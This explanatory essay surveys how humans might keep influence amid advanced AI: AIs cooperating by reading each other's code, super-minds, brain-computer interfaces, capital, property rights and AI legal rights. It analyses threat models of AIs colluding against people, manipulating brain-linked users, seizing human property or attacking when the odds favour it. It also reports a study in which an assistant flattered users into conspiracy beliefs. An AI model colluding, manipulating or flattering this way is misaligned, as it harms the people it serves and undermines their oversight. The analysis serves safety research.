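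FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could get 5 points by cheating them. A third program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but cheats programs that cooperate with everyone.

People would do badly in such a world. A FairBot would cheat them because they have no source code in which it could find proof that they would cooperate. PrudentBot would cheat even people who somehow proved that they would always cooperate with AIs.

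Present AIs are far from being able to prove how another AI will behave by reading its code, because nobody can prove much about the behaviour of a network with billions of weights. An AI would also need evidence that the code it had read was the code actually running. Recognising a copy of itself is much easier than proving something about an unfamiliar AI, so AIs might at first form cliques with others that run the same model.

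Cooperation between programs is one way AIs with different goals could come to act as one bloc towards people. A reader of Beren's talk pointed out that Yudkowsky, whom people often accuse of ignoring futures with many AIs, co-wrote the paper and had considered how superintelligent AIs might cooperate in this way.

Even if AIs could make reliable deals, those in a bloc would still have to agree on the terms, including how to divide the gains. An aligned AI with some power could demand safety for people as a condition of joining. People's safety would then depend on how much the others needed that AI.

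### Super-minds and their rebels

Beren imagines super-minds, made of many minds merged so closely that they act as one agent. They might outgrow any human empire, because an AI could send a copy of itself instead of relying, as a pharaoh must, on a general who may seize the throne.

He compares this change to the evolution of animals from single cells. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, whereas a liver cell can leave feeding and defence to the rest of the body. Minds inside a super-mind could likewise become extremely specialised, which would allow many kinds of mind that couldn't survive alone. This could enrich the world or produce Bostrom's workers, who do only one narrow task.

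Beren hopes that a super-mind that grows by recruiting would have better values than a singleton built by one company, because it would have to offer terms that many different minds could accept, as liberalism does. This is plausible while minds are free to refuse. If the super-mind became much stronger than everyone outside it, though, it could change the terms, and it would not need to appeal to people if they had little to contribute. People who joined it might fare better than those outside, but only if it kept some respect for its weaker members.

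AIs might also merge temporarily, joining for a large project and separating afterwards. Slime moulds do something similar: they live as single cells for part of their lives, then gather into one body to reproduce and disperse again. One reader of the talk added that people already share goals to some degree with friends, families and employers, and benefit from belonging to many overlapping groups. Loose groups like these would leave their members more independent than cells that each have one place in a body.

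Any super-mind would also have to control its parts. Beren compares a part that starts copying itself for its own benefit to cancer. If such a part doubled every hour unchecked, there would be about a billion copies after 30 hours. A super-mind would need to catch these parts quickly, perhaps by resetting its parts as in Shulman's superorganisms.

This defence is morally risky, because a part might rebel for good reasons. If an AI objected to how a super-mind treated people, its objection would look much like a malfunction. The better a super-mind became at suppressing dissent, the harder it would be for anyone inside it to correct its values.

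### The limits set by light

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a super-mind can work together. The table shows how long signals take to cross different distances. The last column shows how much thinking a part could do while waiting for a reply if it thought 100 times as fast as a person.

| Distance | One way | Question and answer | Thinking done while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
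| Straight through the Earth | 43 milliseconds | 85 milliseconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Across a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| To Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 4.4 years | 8.7 years | 870 years |

A mind spread over the whole Earth could make decisions about as fast as a person, because signals can cross the planet in less than the several hundred milliseconds people need for a conscious step of thought. A mind spread over a sphere around the Sun would need at least half an hour to send a message to the opposite side and get a reply. Its parts could still think quickly by themselves, so it would probably work more like a federation, with local minds making most decisions and consulting the rest only on matters that are important or can wait.

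An AI at Alpha Centauri that met an unexpected danger couldn't wait almost nine years for advice from home. It would have to act alone, and its values might drift. Suppose it thought 100 times as fast as a human and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting change in its values for each human year's worth of thinking. The chance of at least one such change during a single exchange with home would be about 58%.

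Beren concludes that the better a mind can align its distant copies, the farther it can spread while remaining one agent. A mind that expects a probe to end up with different values may see no benefit in sending it. But only minds that care what their descendants value would hold back for this reason. A power-maximiser willing to let any kind of successor grow could send its probes anyway and reach the empty stars first.

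## Could brain-computer interfaces keep people influential?

AIs may be able to share skills, merge, and exchange internal states directly, while people still have to talk and type. One proposed remedy is to connect people to AI systems with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both.

In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Beren supported this proposal by arguing that brains and large neural networks represent the world in similar ways, so a fairly simple translator could connect them. He also claimed that the only fundamental obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information a device can read and write each second, and that people will have to merge with AI systems to keep up with independent ones. In his later talk, he still suggested better BCIs as a way for people to take part in a society of AIs instead of only observing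 it.

Several well-known technologists share this hope. Elon Musk presents his company Neuralink's brain chips as a way to keep pace with superintelligent AI (Olson, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, 2026). The inventor Ray Kurzweil has joined a start-up that wants people to snort nanoparticles that would connect their brains to computers (Fortune, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026). In a talk reported by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would resist implants for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in.

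Beren's claims could be partly right. But even if brains and AIs encoded information in the same way, people would still fall behind AIs if the link between them were slow, and a fast link might only help AIs influence people.

### Do brains and neural networks represent the world alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map. "Dog" might be close to "wolf" and far from "invoice". Two networks can use completely different numbers and still place the same things close together, just as turning a map upside down doesn't change the distances between places.

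*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they checked how many of its nearest neighbours in a vision model were also its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models.

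They also offered a mathematical reason. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to two things, a and b, approaches

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the similarity is log 8, whether the network learned from sounds, pictures or text. But the proof requires every medium to capture all the information about an event. As Huh and colleagues point out, no picture plainly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may never fully describe a total solar eclipse.

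The agreement they measured was also low, at 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test uses ten neighbours, the two models share fewer than two of them on average. A score of 0.16 is still far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with a thousand pictures.

Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. After the paper corrected for such effects, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed about which things are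 near neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the signs of overall convergence, so the question remains open. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer language models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two vision models or two language models do.

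The evidence about brains is more disputed. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) compared language models with recordings of brain activity during natural language. In 196 of 414 tests, the models' internal states predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline did. But in none of those tests did they also beat stricter controls, such as random numbers or the model's own states shifted in time. These controls often do well because speech has a regular rhythm, so almost anything that changes at the right pace predicts some brain activity.

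Jia doesn't treat this as a conclusion about all language models, and the test was very demanding. One part of it compares patterns across brain areas. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed that part, but comparisons between different people in another dataset didn't. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reached the more moderate conclusion that the match between models and brains holds across languages and types of model, but probably reflects shared word meanings more than shared ways of computing.

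So the claim that brains and networks represent things similarly is partly right, at least for pictures and word meanings. Beren goes further and says AI systems represent moral values in the same way as people. Even if they do, they could represent a value without caring about it, just as a swindler may understand honesty well and still cheat people.

### Would a simple translator be enough?

Beren expects the translation between brains and networks to be mostly linear, so that each number in one code is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. A rotation is an especially simple linear translation because it leaves distances unchanged. One reader asked whether he meant this literally for the brain and suggested citing evidence, since biological neurons work very differently from artificial ones.

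Simple translation between AI models often works. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator between text models' embeddings, trained without any sentence encoded by both models. For most pairs of models, it matched more than 90% of embeddings to the right text from about 8,000 candidates. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) did as well or better with a linear translator that needed 60,000 examples instead of two million.

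These translators were much less reliable on unfamiliar material. One that Jha and colleagues trained on ordinary questions and answers matched 84% of new texts of the same kind, but only 1% of medical records. Others did far better on the records, and a few matched all of them. This weakness matters because a BCI would have to handle thoughts that weren't in its training data.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied the same approach to eight people who had looked at thousands of pictures in a brain scanner. For each pair of people, the researchers learned a rotation that maps one person's brain responses onto the other's, using different pictures for each person. They then took one person's response to a new picture and looked for the matching response among 515 from another person. They found it 78% of the time, compared with 0.2%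 by chance. When they used an AI model's internal code as a go-between, they found it 35% to 48% of the time.

This is impressive evidence that people's brains organise what they see in similar ways. It supports Beren's hope for communication between people more than his hope for communication between people and AIs, because going through an AI's code gave worse results. The method is also far from reading thoughts. Picking one picture out of 515 takes about nine bits of information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and the researchers averaged three viewings of each picture to do it. Nobody knows whether a rotation could also translate a plan, a doubt or a sense of duty.

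### How much information can a link carry?

The most successful implants help people who can no longer speak. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) describes one that records 192 channels of signals from the brain areas that control speech. Software identifies the sounds the person is trying to make and turns them into sentences. In 2023 it produced 62 words a minute and got nearly one word in four wrong. CBHD's *Brain-Computer Interface Technology’s Impact on Human Personhood, Identity, and Dignity* describes a slower but more accurate implant that let a patient converse at 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy.

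Each of these results comes from a single patient. For someone who would otherwise manage 10 to 15 words a minute with other aids, the implant is an enormous improvement. But as *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains, it restores a lost link between intention and action. Healthy people still have that link, and theirs is faster than the implant.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that almost all human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The table also uses one bit per letter for other channels, assuming five letters per word.

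| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Communication aids without an implant | 10–15 | about 1 |
| The more accurate speech implant | 32 | 2.7 |
| The faster speech implant, before counting errors | 62 | 5.2 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 12.5 |
| One 100-gigabit cable in a data centre | – | 100 billion |

At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 317 years to send what the cable carries in one second. All eight billion people together would produce 80 billion bits a second, so a single cable could carry everything humanity says and does and still have spare capacity.

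Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk might as well use a telephone as a Neuralink implant, because his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second. This is a good objection to the idea that an implant would let people make or express decisions much faster, since more electrodes won't help if the slow part is choosing what to say.

But the estimate covers only what people do, not everything that happens in their brains. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, according to the same paper. A direct link might read some of this brain activity without the person having to put it into words. An architect could perhaps share an imagined building at once instead of describing it for an hour. This would make experiences easier to share, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone think faster.

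A few bits can also have great influence. A president needs only one to approve or reject a treaty. At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours could in theory make 576,000 yes-or-no choices a day. The time people need to understand a choice limits their influence more often than the speed at which they can communicate it.

### Writing to the brain

Reading information from a brain is easier than sending information into one. Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain, can calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and newer versions adjust themselves to the patient's brain activity. This changes how the brain works but doesn't give the patient any information. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that did send messages into a brain. Two people watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether to turn a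 falling block. A computer read their decisions from their brain waves and passed them to a third person, who couldn't see the screen, by stimulating that person's brain with magnetic pulses. Each message was a single bit, indicating whether to turn the block.

Beren imagines people downloading skills, as in the film *The Matrix*. The small LoRA module described earlier contains about 131,000 numbers for one of a model's many weight matrices. At 16 bits per number, a person who takes in 10 bits a second would need 58 hours without a break to receive those numbers.

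A faster device would shorten the transfer, but the brain would still have to change its own connections. One of Beren's readers objected that neurons can't rewire themselves that quickly, so the skill would have to stay in an artificial part of the mind. A skill module would also be hard to fit to a particular brain, since modules transfer poorly even between AI models and no two brains have the same wiring. In practice, "downloading" a skill might mean having constant access to an AI that already has it.

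### Growing together gradually

*Coalescing Minds* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, suggests a way to avoid building a translator in advance. Surgeons would attach an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, and the brain and exocortex would learn to work together. The brain already does something similar when healthy areas take over work from damaged ones. Over the years, more of a person's memories and habits might come to depend on the exocortex.

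Two people could then connect their exocortices. At first this might only help them communicate better, but with enough connections they might become one mind. Sotala and Valpola compare this to a split-brain operation in reverse. In a split-brain operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain, after which each half can perceive things that the other doesn't.

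The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, contains about 200 million fibres, whereas Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If two minds need a connection as rich as the corpus callosum, present devices fall short by a factor of almost 200,000.

An exocortex might also let a person outlive their brain, if most of their memory and personality had moved into the artificial part before the biological part died. Without neurons, the remaining mind would no longer be limited by their speed. It would be close to an upload, and it could copy itself and rent modules as the uploads in Bostrom's scenarios do.

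### Four kinds of collective mind

Lyreskog and colleagues classify technologies for thinking together by how directly they act on the brain and by how many directions information flows in.

| Kind | How people are connected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DigiMinds | Indirectly, with little joint thinking | Social media |
| UniMinds | Brain to brain, mostly from a few senders to a few receivers | BrainNet |
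| NetMinds | Indirectly, with information flowing among many people | Software that combines a group's judgements |
| MacroMinds | Brain to brain, in all directions | None yet |

In a weak UniMind or MacroMind, separate people work together, while in a strong one they form a new joint being.

NetMinds need no surgery, so they deserve more attention from anyone who wants people to remain influential. Lyreskog and colleagues report that such software has improved group decisions in experiments, including sports predictions and pneumonia diagnoses. Beren hopes that BCIs will turn people into "supercoordinators" who can defend their interests together. Better ways of voting, forecasting and bargaining might achieve some of this coordination much sooner.

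As links become more direct and run in more directions, it gets harder to tell who made a decision. Suppose ten people and an AI form a MacroMind that sells a company, and each of the ten remembers wanting the sale. The wish may have begun with one of them, with the AI, or with the way the software combined their signals. Lyreskog and colleagues worry that such a link could give people new desires without their being able to tell where those desires came from. If the group is a strong MacroMind, it may not make sense to ask which of the ten has influence.

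### The brain as the slow part

Even a perfect brain-computer link leaves a biological brain in the system. Suppose a manager takes ten minutes to make a decision, spending eight minutes reading and discussing and two minutes thinking. A perfect link might eliminate the eight minutes and make the decision five times faster, but improving the link could not shorten the two minutes of thinking.

The next table assumes that AIs work 1,000 times as fast as people. It shows how fast a partnership between people and AIs works if some share of the job always has to wait for a human. That share is measured by the time people would need to do it.

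| Share of the job that needs a human | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

If people do even 1% of a partnership's work, a rival without people is 11 times as fast. Competition would therefore push partnerships to give their human members less and less of the work, however good their brain-computer interfaces were. People could still set the overall goals, as the parent in Carlsmith's example directs the guard, but they would hardly need an implant for that because they could do it by talking.

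Enhanced people would also face the selection pressures that AIs face. Someone who used an implant to switch off grief or homesickness might work longer and earn more than someone who kept those feelings. Beren accepts this, and wrote that it makes little difference in the long run whether ordinary people compete with AIs or with their own enhanced descendants. He suggests that people who have merged with AIs could together prevent uncontrolled populations of AIs from evolving. That might work, but people would stay in charge because they had prevented this evolution, not because implants had made them competitive.

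Phoenix's comparison with smartphones has a similar weakness. He expects people to accept implants because their colleagues have them. But if everyone has an implant, nobody gains an advantage over anyone else, and everyone depends on the companies that supply them. People may want implants and still have less influence after getting them.

### Who would influence whom?

A two-way link also lets AIs affect people. One of Beren's readers asked why a direct connection would let people control AIs better than a keyboard does, and how anyone would notice an AI manipulating a group of connected people. Another reader thought a clever design might reduce such risks, but admitted that the problem might have no reliable solution.

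Manipulating someone through a brain-computer interface doesn't require reading complicated thoughts. Adaptive stimulation for depression already acts on brain circuits involved in mood. An AI or a hacker that could make a person slightly uneasy about one plan and slightly confident about another might get its way without arguing for it. Volunteers in one brain-scanning experiment disrupted mind-reading by thinking about something else, but it is less clear how people could resist a change in what they want.

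*Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes sensible safeguards for medical devices. The devices would process raw brain signals in or near the implant and send out only simple commands. Commercial devices would read only the areas that control movement unless the patient agreed to more. Stimulation would stay within limits approved in advance. But each safeguard also restricts what an implant can do, so the safer an implant is, the less it can help people keep up with AI. For example, a device that reads only movement commands can't share a building its user imagines, and one that can barely stimulate the brain can't teach a skill.

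Even an honest AI could gradually take over a person's decisions. Another reader asked how anyone could stay independent when attached to a mind that makes the better decision 90% of the time. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, the person is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 42% of questions, and the AI is right in 86% of those cases. The person would get the most answers right by always deferring to the AI, but their own judgement would then have no effect on the decisions.

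This argument is much stronger for questions of fact than for questions about what to want. A patient can trust a doctor completely about an operation's chances of success and still decide whether the extra years are worth the pain. But people often discover what they want by making choices and living with the results. Someone who has accepted an AI's advice on every choice since childhood may have few wishes of their own. This could happen with a phone too, but an implant would make it easier, because the advice might feel like the person's own idea.

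People also disagree about whether a merged humanity would be worth having. One reader thought that turning people into a hive mind didn't sound like a valuable future, and wondered what would happen to the satisfaction of learning if anyone could know anything at once. Another put survival ahead of worth, replying that even living like ants in a colony would preserve more humanity than extinction or life as a computer program.

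### Would the links arrive in time?

In 2023 Beren thought working BCIs seemed feasible "within a few decades". If the number of electrodes in an implant doubled every two years from 1,024, it would take about 35 years to match the number of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Surgeons would also have to place the electrodes safely, and the devices would have to send signals to the brain as well as read them.

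AI is advancing faster than BCIs, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. A reader of Beren's post expected robots to develop faster than BCIs too, and so thought machines might do essentially all paid work before anyone could merge with them.

AI may also speed up research on implants. Better software can already extract more information from the same brain signals, and AIs might design better electrodes. But however good the design, doctors would still need years to learn whether an implant remains safe after a decade. People would also be relying on the AIs they hoped to keep up with, so those AIs would have to be powerful and willing to help before the implants were ready.

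Patients and the rich would probably get such links first. One commenter feared conflict, or even war, between people who had joined the network and people who couldn't or wouldn't. The commenter also described a more peaceful possibility, in which unconnected communities live somewhat like the Amish and have enough children to sustain their numbers. They would need land and some reason for their far more powerful neighbours to let them keep it.

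## Can people keep influence through ownership, government and culture?

Communities that refused implants would need land, and their more powerful neighbours would have to respect their claim to it. Most people today get what they need by earning wages, and they protect it with votes, property and the sympathy of others. They can do this without thinking as fast as a machine, but it may depend on economies, governments and cultures needing people to run, which AI could change.

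### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people also steer institutions without trying, because institutions need people. A café chain has to pay its staff enough to keep them, and the staff spend their wages on things they like, so other companies make those things. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

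Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to build schools and avoid enraging the public. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Cultures need people to hold beliefs and pass them on, so a belief that destroys its followers usually disappears with them.

If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue, protects the government and writes the songs, then the economy, the state and culture depend less on people. People's deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike has little effect when nobody needs the workers. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Firms would adopt AI because they can copy it, run it all night and avoid the minimum wage and payroll taxes. Students would then stop training for jobs they expected to lose, leaving firms even more dependent on AI.

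Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs and could die, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

### How one loss leads to another

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from companies. AI then takes over most office work, and soon people pay 20 and a few AI companies pay 80.

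A general strike used to threaten most of the government's income, and now it threatens a fifth. An AI company that talks of moving its data centres abroad threatens far more. When the finance minister needs to save money, universities look easy to cut because graduates no longer bring in much tax.

The government also starts paying every citizen a basic income. This prevents poverty, but it makes citizens depend on the government for money, when the government used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people make up for their weakness in the economy by relying more on the state, just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

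People without jobs spend more of their evenings with AI companions, which are patient, affectionate and always available. Users are fond of their companions and vote against parties that would restrict them, even if the companions spread no propaganda. A law that requires a human manager in every large firm loses support, and parliament repeals it. More people lose their jobs, the taxes they pay fall from 20 to 5, and the government has even less reason to worry about them.

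Every step in this scenario could be popular when it happens. There is some evidence that governments become indifferent to their citizens when they don't depend on their taxes. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but the end of human work would be harder to survive.

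### Would owning capital be enough?

People who can't earn wages might live on income from capital, such as machines, buildings and software, or shares in the companies that own them. Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why capital would become much more important. Until now, it has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that could do every job wouldn't need workers, so their owners could keep adding more and eventually collect nearly all income.

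Very few people own much of the capital that would gain. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Poorer families with some wealth mostly hold it in a house, which isn't used to build robots. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42 and wealth scores 0.75. Trammell and Patel say that income inequality could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They think only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop the gap from widening further.

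Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is giving modern equipment to workers who produce little without it. So even if owners stayed in charge, most people might not be owners. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with few savings might have no way to support themselves.

Wages might not vanish, though. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* offers an example in which people get tired of machine-made goods. Their satisfaction from an amount K of those goods and an amount L of human work is

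u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

People in this example could live well without any human work at all. But if each good earns what one more unit of it is worth to buyers, labour's share of income is

L·e^(−L) / (L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K))

With labour (L) fixed at 1, labour's share of income rises from 9% when capital (K) is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machine goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while human nurses and singers remain as scarce as before. Labour's share rises this way only if the buyers are people who want human company. An AI that spends its income on chips would not hire a singer. Forethought still thinks that typical wages will probably shrink to a small fraction of their present share of GDP.

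### Why owners might lose control

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even capital owners would stay in charge. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when railways and factories needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years, they had lost most or all of their power, in some countries without any violence.

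One reason was that the most profitable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and owning land didn't guarantee a share of the factories. Buying a little of everything might not protect investors today from a similar change, because index funds hold mostly established companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily buy into. Some of those companies hardly need outside money, because they grow quickly from a small first investment.

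Landowners also knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. They didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner kept what it earned above the rent. Similarly, people who lent capital to independent AIs wouldn't know what the AIs could do with it. The AIs would keep part of the gain, reinvest it and gradually build up their own capital.

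Suppose people start with all the capital, and a fixed fraction of the returns on their capital leaks to AIs that reinvest everything. After n doublings of the economy, people's share of capital is 2^(−leak × n), where leak is that fraction. The givers' share of the AI population shrank in the same way.

| Share of returns that leaks | People's share of capital after 10 doublings | People's wealth after 10 doublings | People's share after 44 doublings |
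|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,024 times today's | 100% |
| 1% | 93% | 955 times today's | 74% |
| 10% | 50% | 512 times today's | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 32 times today's | 0.00002% |

Beren thinks that established owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which would put people in the last row or below it. In that row, people would be 32 times as rich after the economy doubled ten times, but would own 3% of it. Beren accepts this, and thinks people could live better than today's billionaires while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

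Owners who spend some of their returns lose share to owners who reinvest everything. If capital returns 10% a year and a family spends two percentage points of that, its wealth grows by only 8%. By the time the other owners' capital has doubled ten times, the family's share of total wealth has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. People who live off their capital therefore fall behind any owner, human or AI, that reinvests all its returns.

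Beren adds that owners often have little control over what they own. Shareholders spread their attention over hundreds of companies, so they know each one less well than its managers do. If the managers were AIs that worked faster than any investor could follow, people might lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the families who kept their money and forget those who lost it to conquest, revolution or land reform. Both comments are compatible with Beren's main claim, because a duke's descendant may be rich without having any say in how the country is run.

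A more serious objection, from another reader, is that people whose AIs were fully loyal and as capable as any others would have no trouble understanding new industries or controlling their managers. It would be as if aristocrats who held a given share of capital also had the same share of all industrialists and workers trying to make them richer. This applies the strategy-stealing assumption to investment, and it removes most of Beren's leaks, but not the one that comes from spending. It also requires loyal AIs to be at least as competitive as disloyal ones.

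### Who would enforce property among AIs?

The dispute over capital assumes that property rights will still hold. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that owning something often means that a state or a company records it as a row in a database. The row matters because a state can notice violations, has the force to stop them and chooses to act as an independent enforcer.

In an economy run by AIs, the state would need AIs to do most of the work of detecting violations of property rights and enforcing those rights. A human owner's claim would then hold only as far as those AIs were willing to uphold it. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume this willingness without saying so. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim on superintelligent AIs to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

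Aligned AIs might uphold property claims. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks it quite possible that AIs will keep following their makers' specifications in the intended spirit. Such AIs might neither seize nor redistribute property, and existing law could survive.

Even AIs that didn't care about people might respect human property to protect their own. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AIs own 99%. If the AIs take the 1%, there is a 5% chance that they stop trusting one another's property rights and lose 30% of their wealth in the disorder. Their expected loss is about 1.5% of all wealth, which is more than the 1% they gain. If people owned 20%, the AIs would gain 20% for an expected loss of only 1.2%. People would therefore be safer with a small share than with a large one, which is a problem if they hope to use their wealth to stay in charge.

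The calculation also depends on AIs fearing that their own property could be taken next. Zvi notes that groups with great wealth and little power have often lost their property in countries that kept protecting everyone else's. AIs could easily treat human owners differently from AI owners, and the risk to their own property would then be close to zero.

### Legal rights for AIs

Putting people and AIs under the same law is one way to make that line harder to draw. Under current law, an AI can't own anything or sue, and people can switch it off at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would do both great harm.

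A promise to leave AIs alone wouldn't help much. *Beyond Control*, a summary of Salib and Goldstein's argument, explains that a slight change in the balance of power could end such a peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both, so each side would have something to lose by attacking.

For example, suppose peace between an AI and people has a 95% chance of lasting from each year to the next, so it lasts 20 years on average. Each year of peace is worth 1 to the AI without trade and 3 with trade. Attacking people has a 50% chance of gaining it 100 and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. On average, attacking is worth 50, peace without trade 20 and peace with trade 60, so trade is enough to prevent the attack.

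Small changes in these numbers would make attacking the better option for the AI. If its chance of winning rises to 70%, attacking is worth 70 and trade no longer deters it. If people have less to sell and a year of trade is worth only 2, peace is worth 40 and the AI attacks even at the original odds. Both changes are likely as AIs improve, so these rights would probably work best early on. They might still give people time to build better safeguards.

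In a shorter version for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein note that the law already gives such rights to companies and nation states. But people run companies, and a court can seize a company's assets or break it up. No higher authority can reliably enforce rules against nation states, and Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners. Powerful AIs might be more like states than companies in this respect.

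In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviews another supporter of the idea, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Zvi describes Assadi's aim as giving AIs a stake in the legal system. Zvi objects that AIs allowed to own capital would end up with all of it, even if everyone kept respecting human property, because they would invest better. If he is right, legal rights for AIs would make people safer from attack but also speed up their loss of influence. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade, depending on whether they care more about human survival or about humans continuing to steer events.

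### What pay figures could show

Employee pay and benefits have made up more than half of US gross domestic income in recent decades. Suppose that share fell below half.

One would expect this if AI were replacing workers, but higher profits in industries with little competition, weaker bargaining by workers or growth in industries that employ few people could have the same effect. This measure also leaves out what self-employed people earn, so comparing it with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite would greatly exaggerate the fall. And a smaller share needn't mean lower pay. If national income grows by 4% and pay by 3%, labour's share falls even though workers earn more.

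Rising wages would not prove that workers are safe either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because people are still essential for the rest, but collapse shortly before full automation.

### What conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people losing influence over their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then assessed the rest for the risk that the AI might distort what the user believes, make moral judgements for the user, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. It rated each of these three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.

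Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

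Most of the risk to users' beliefs came from the AI agreeing with their ideas rather than inventing new ones. It told users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them, or that they really were prophets. Other users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

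These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, to actions in 0.018%, and to moral judgements in none. The true figures could be higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

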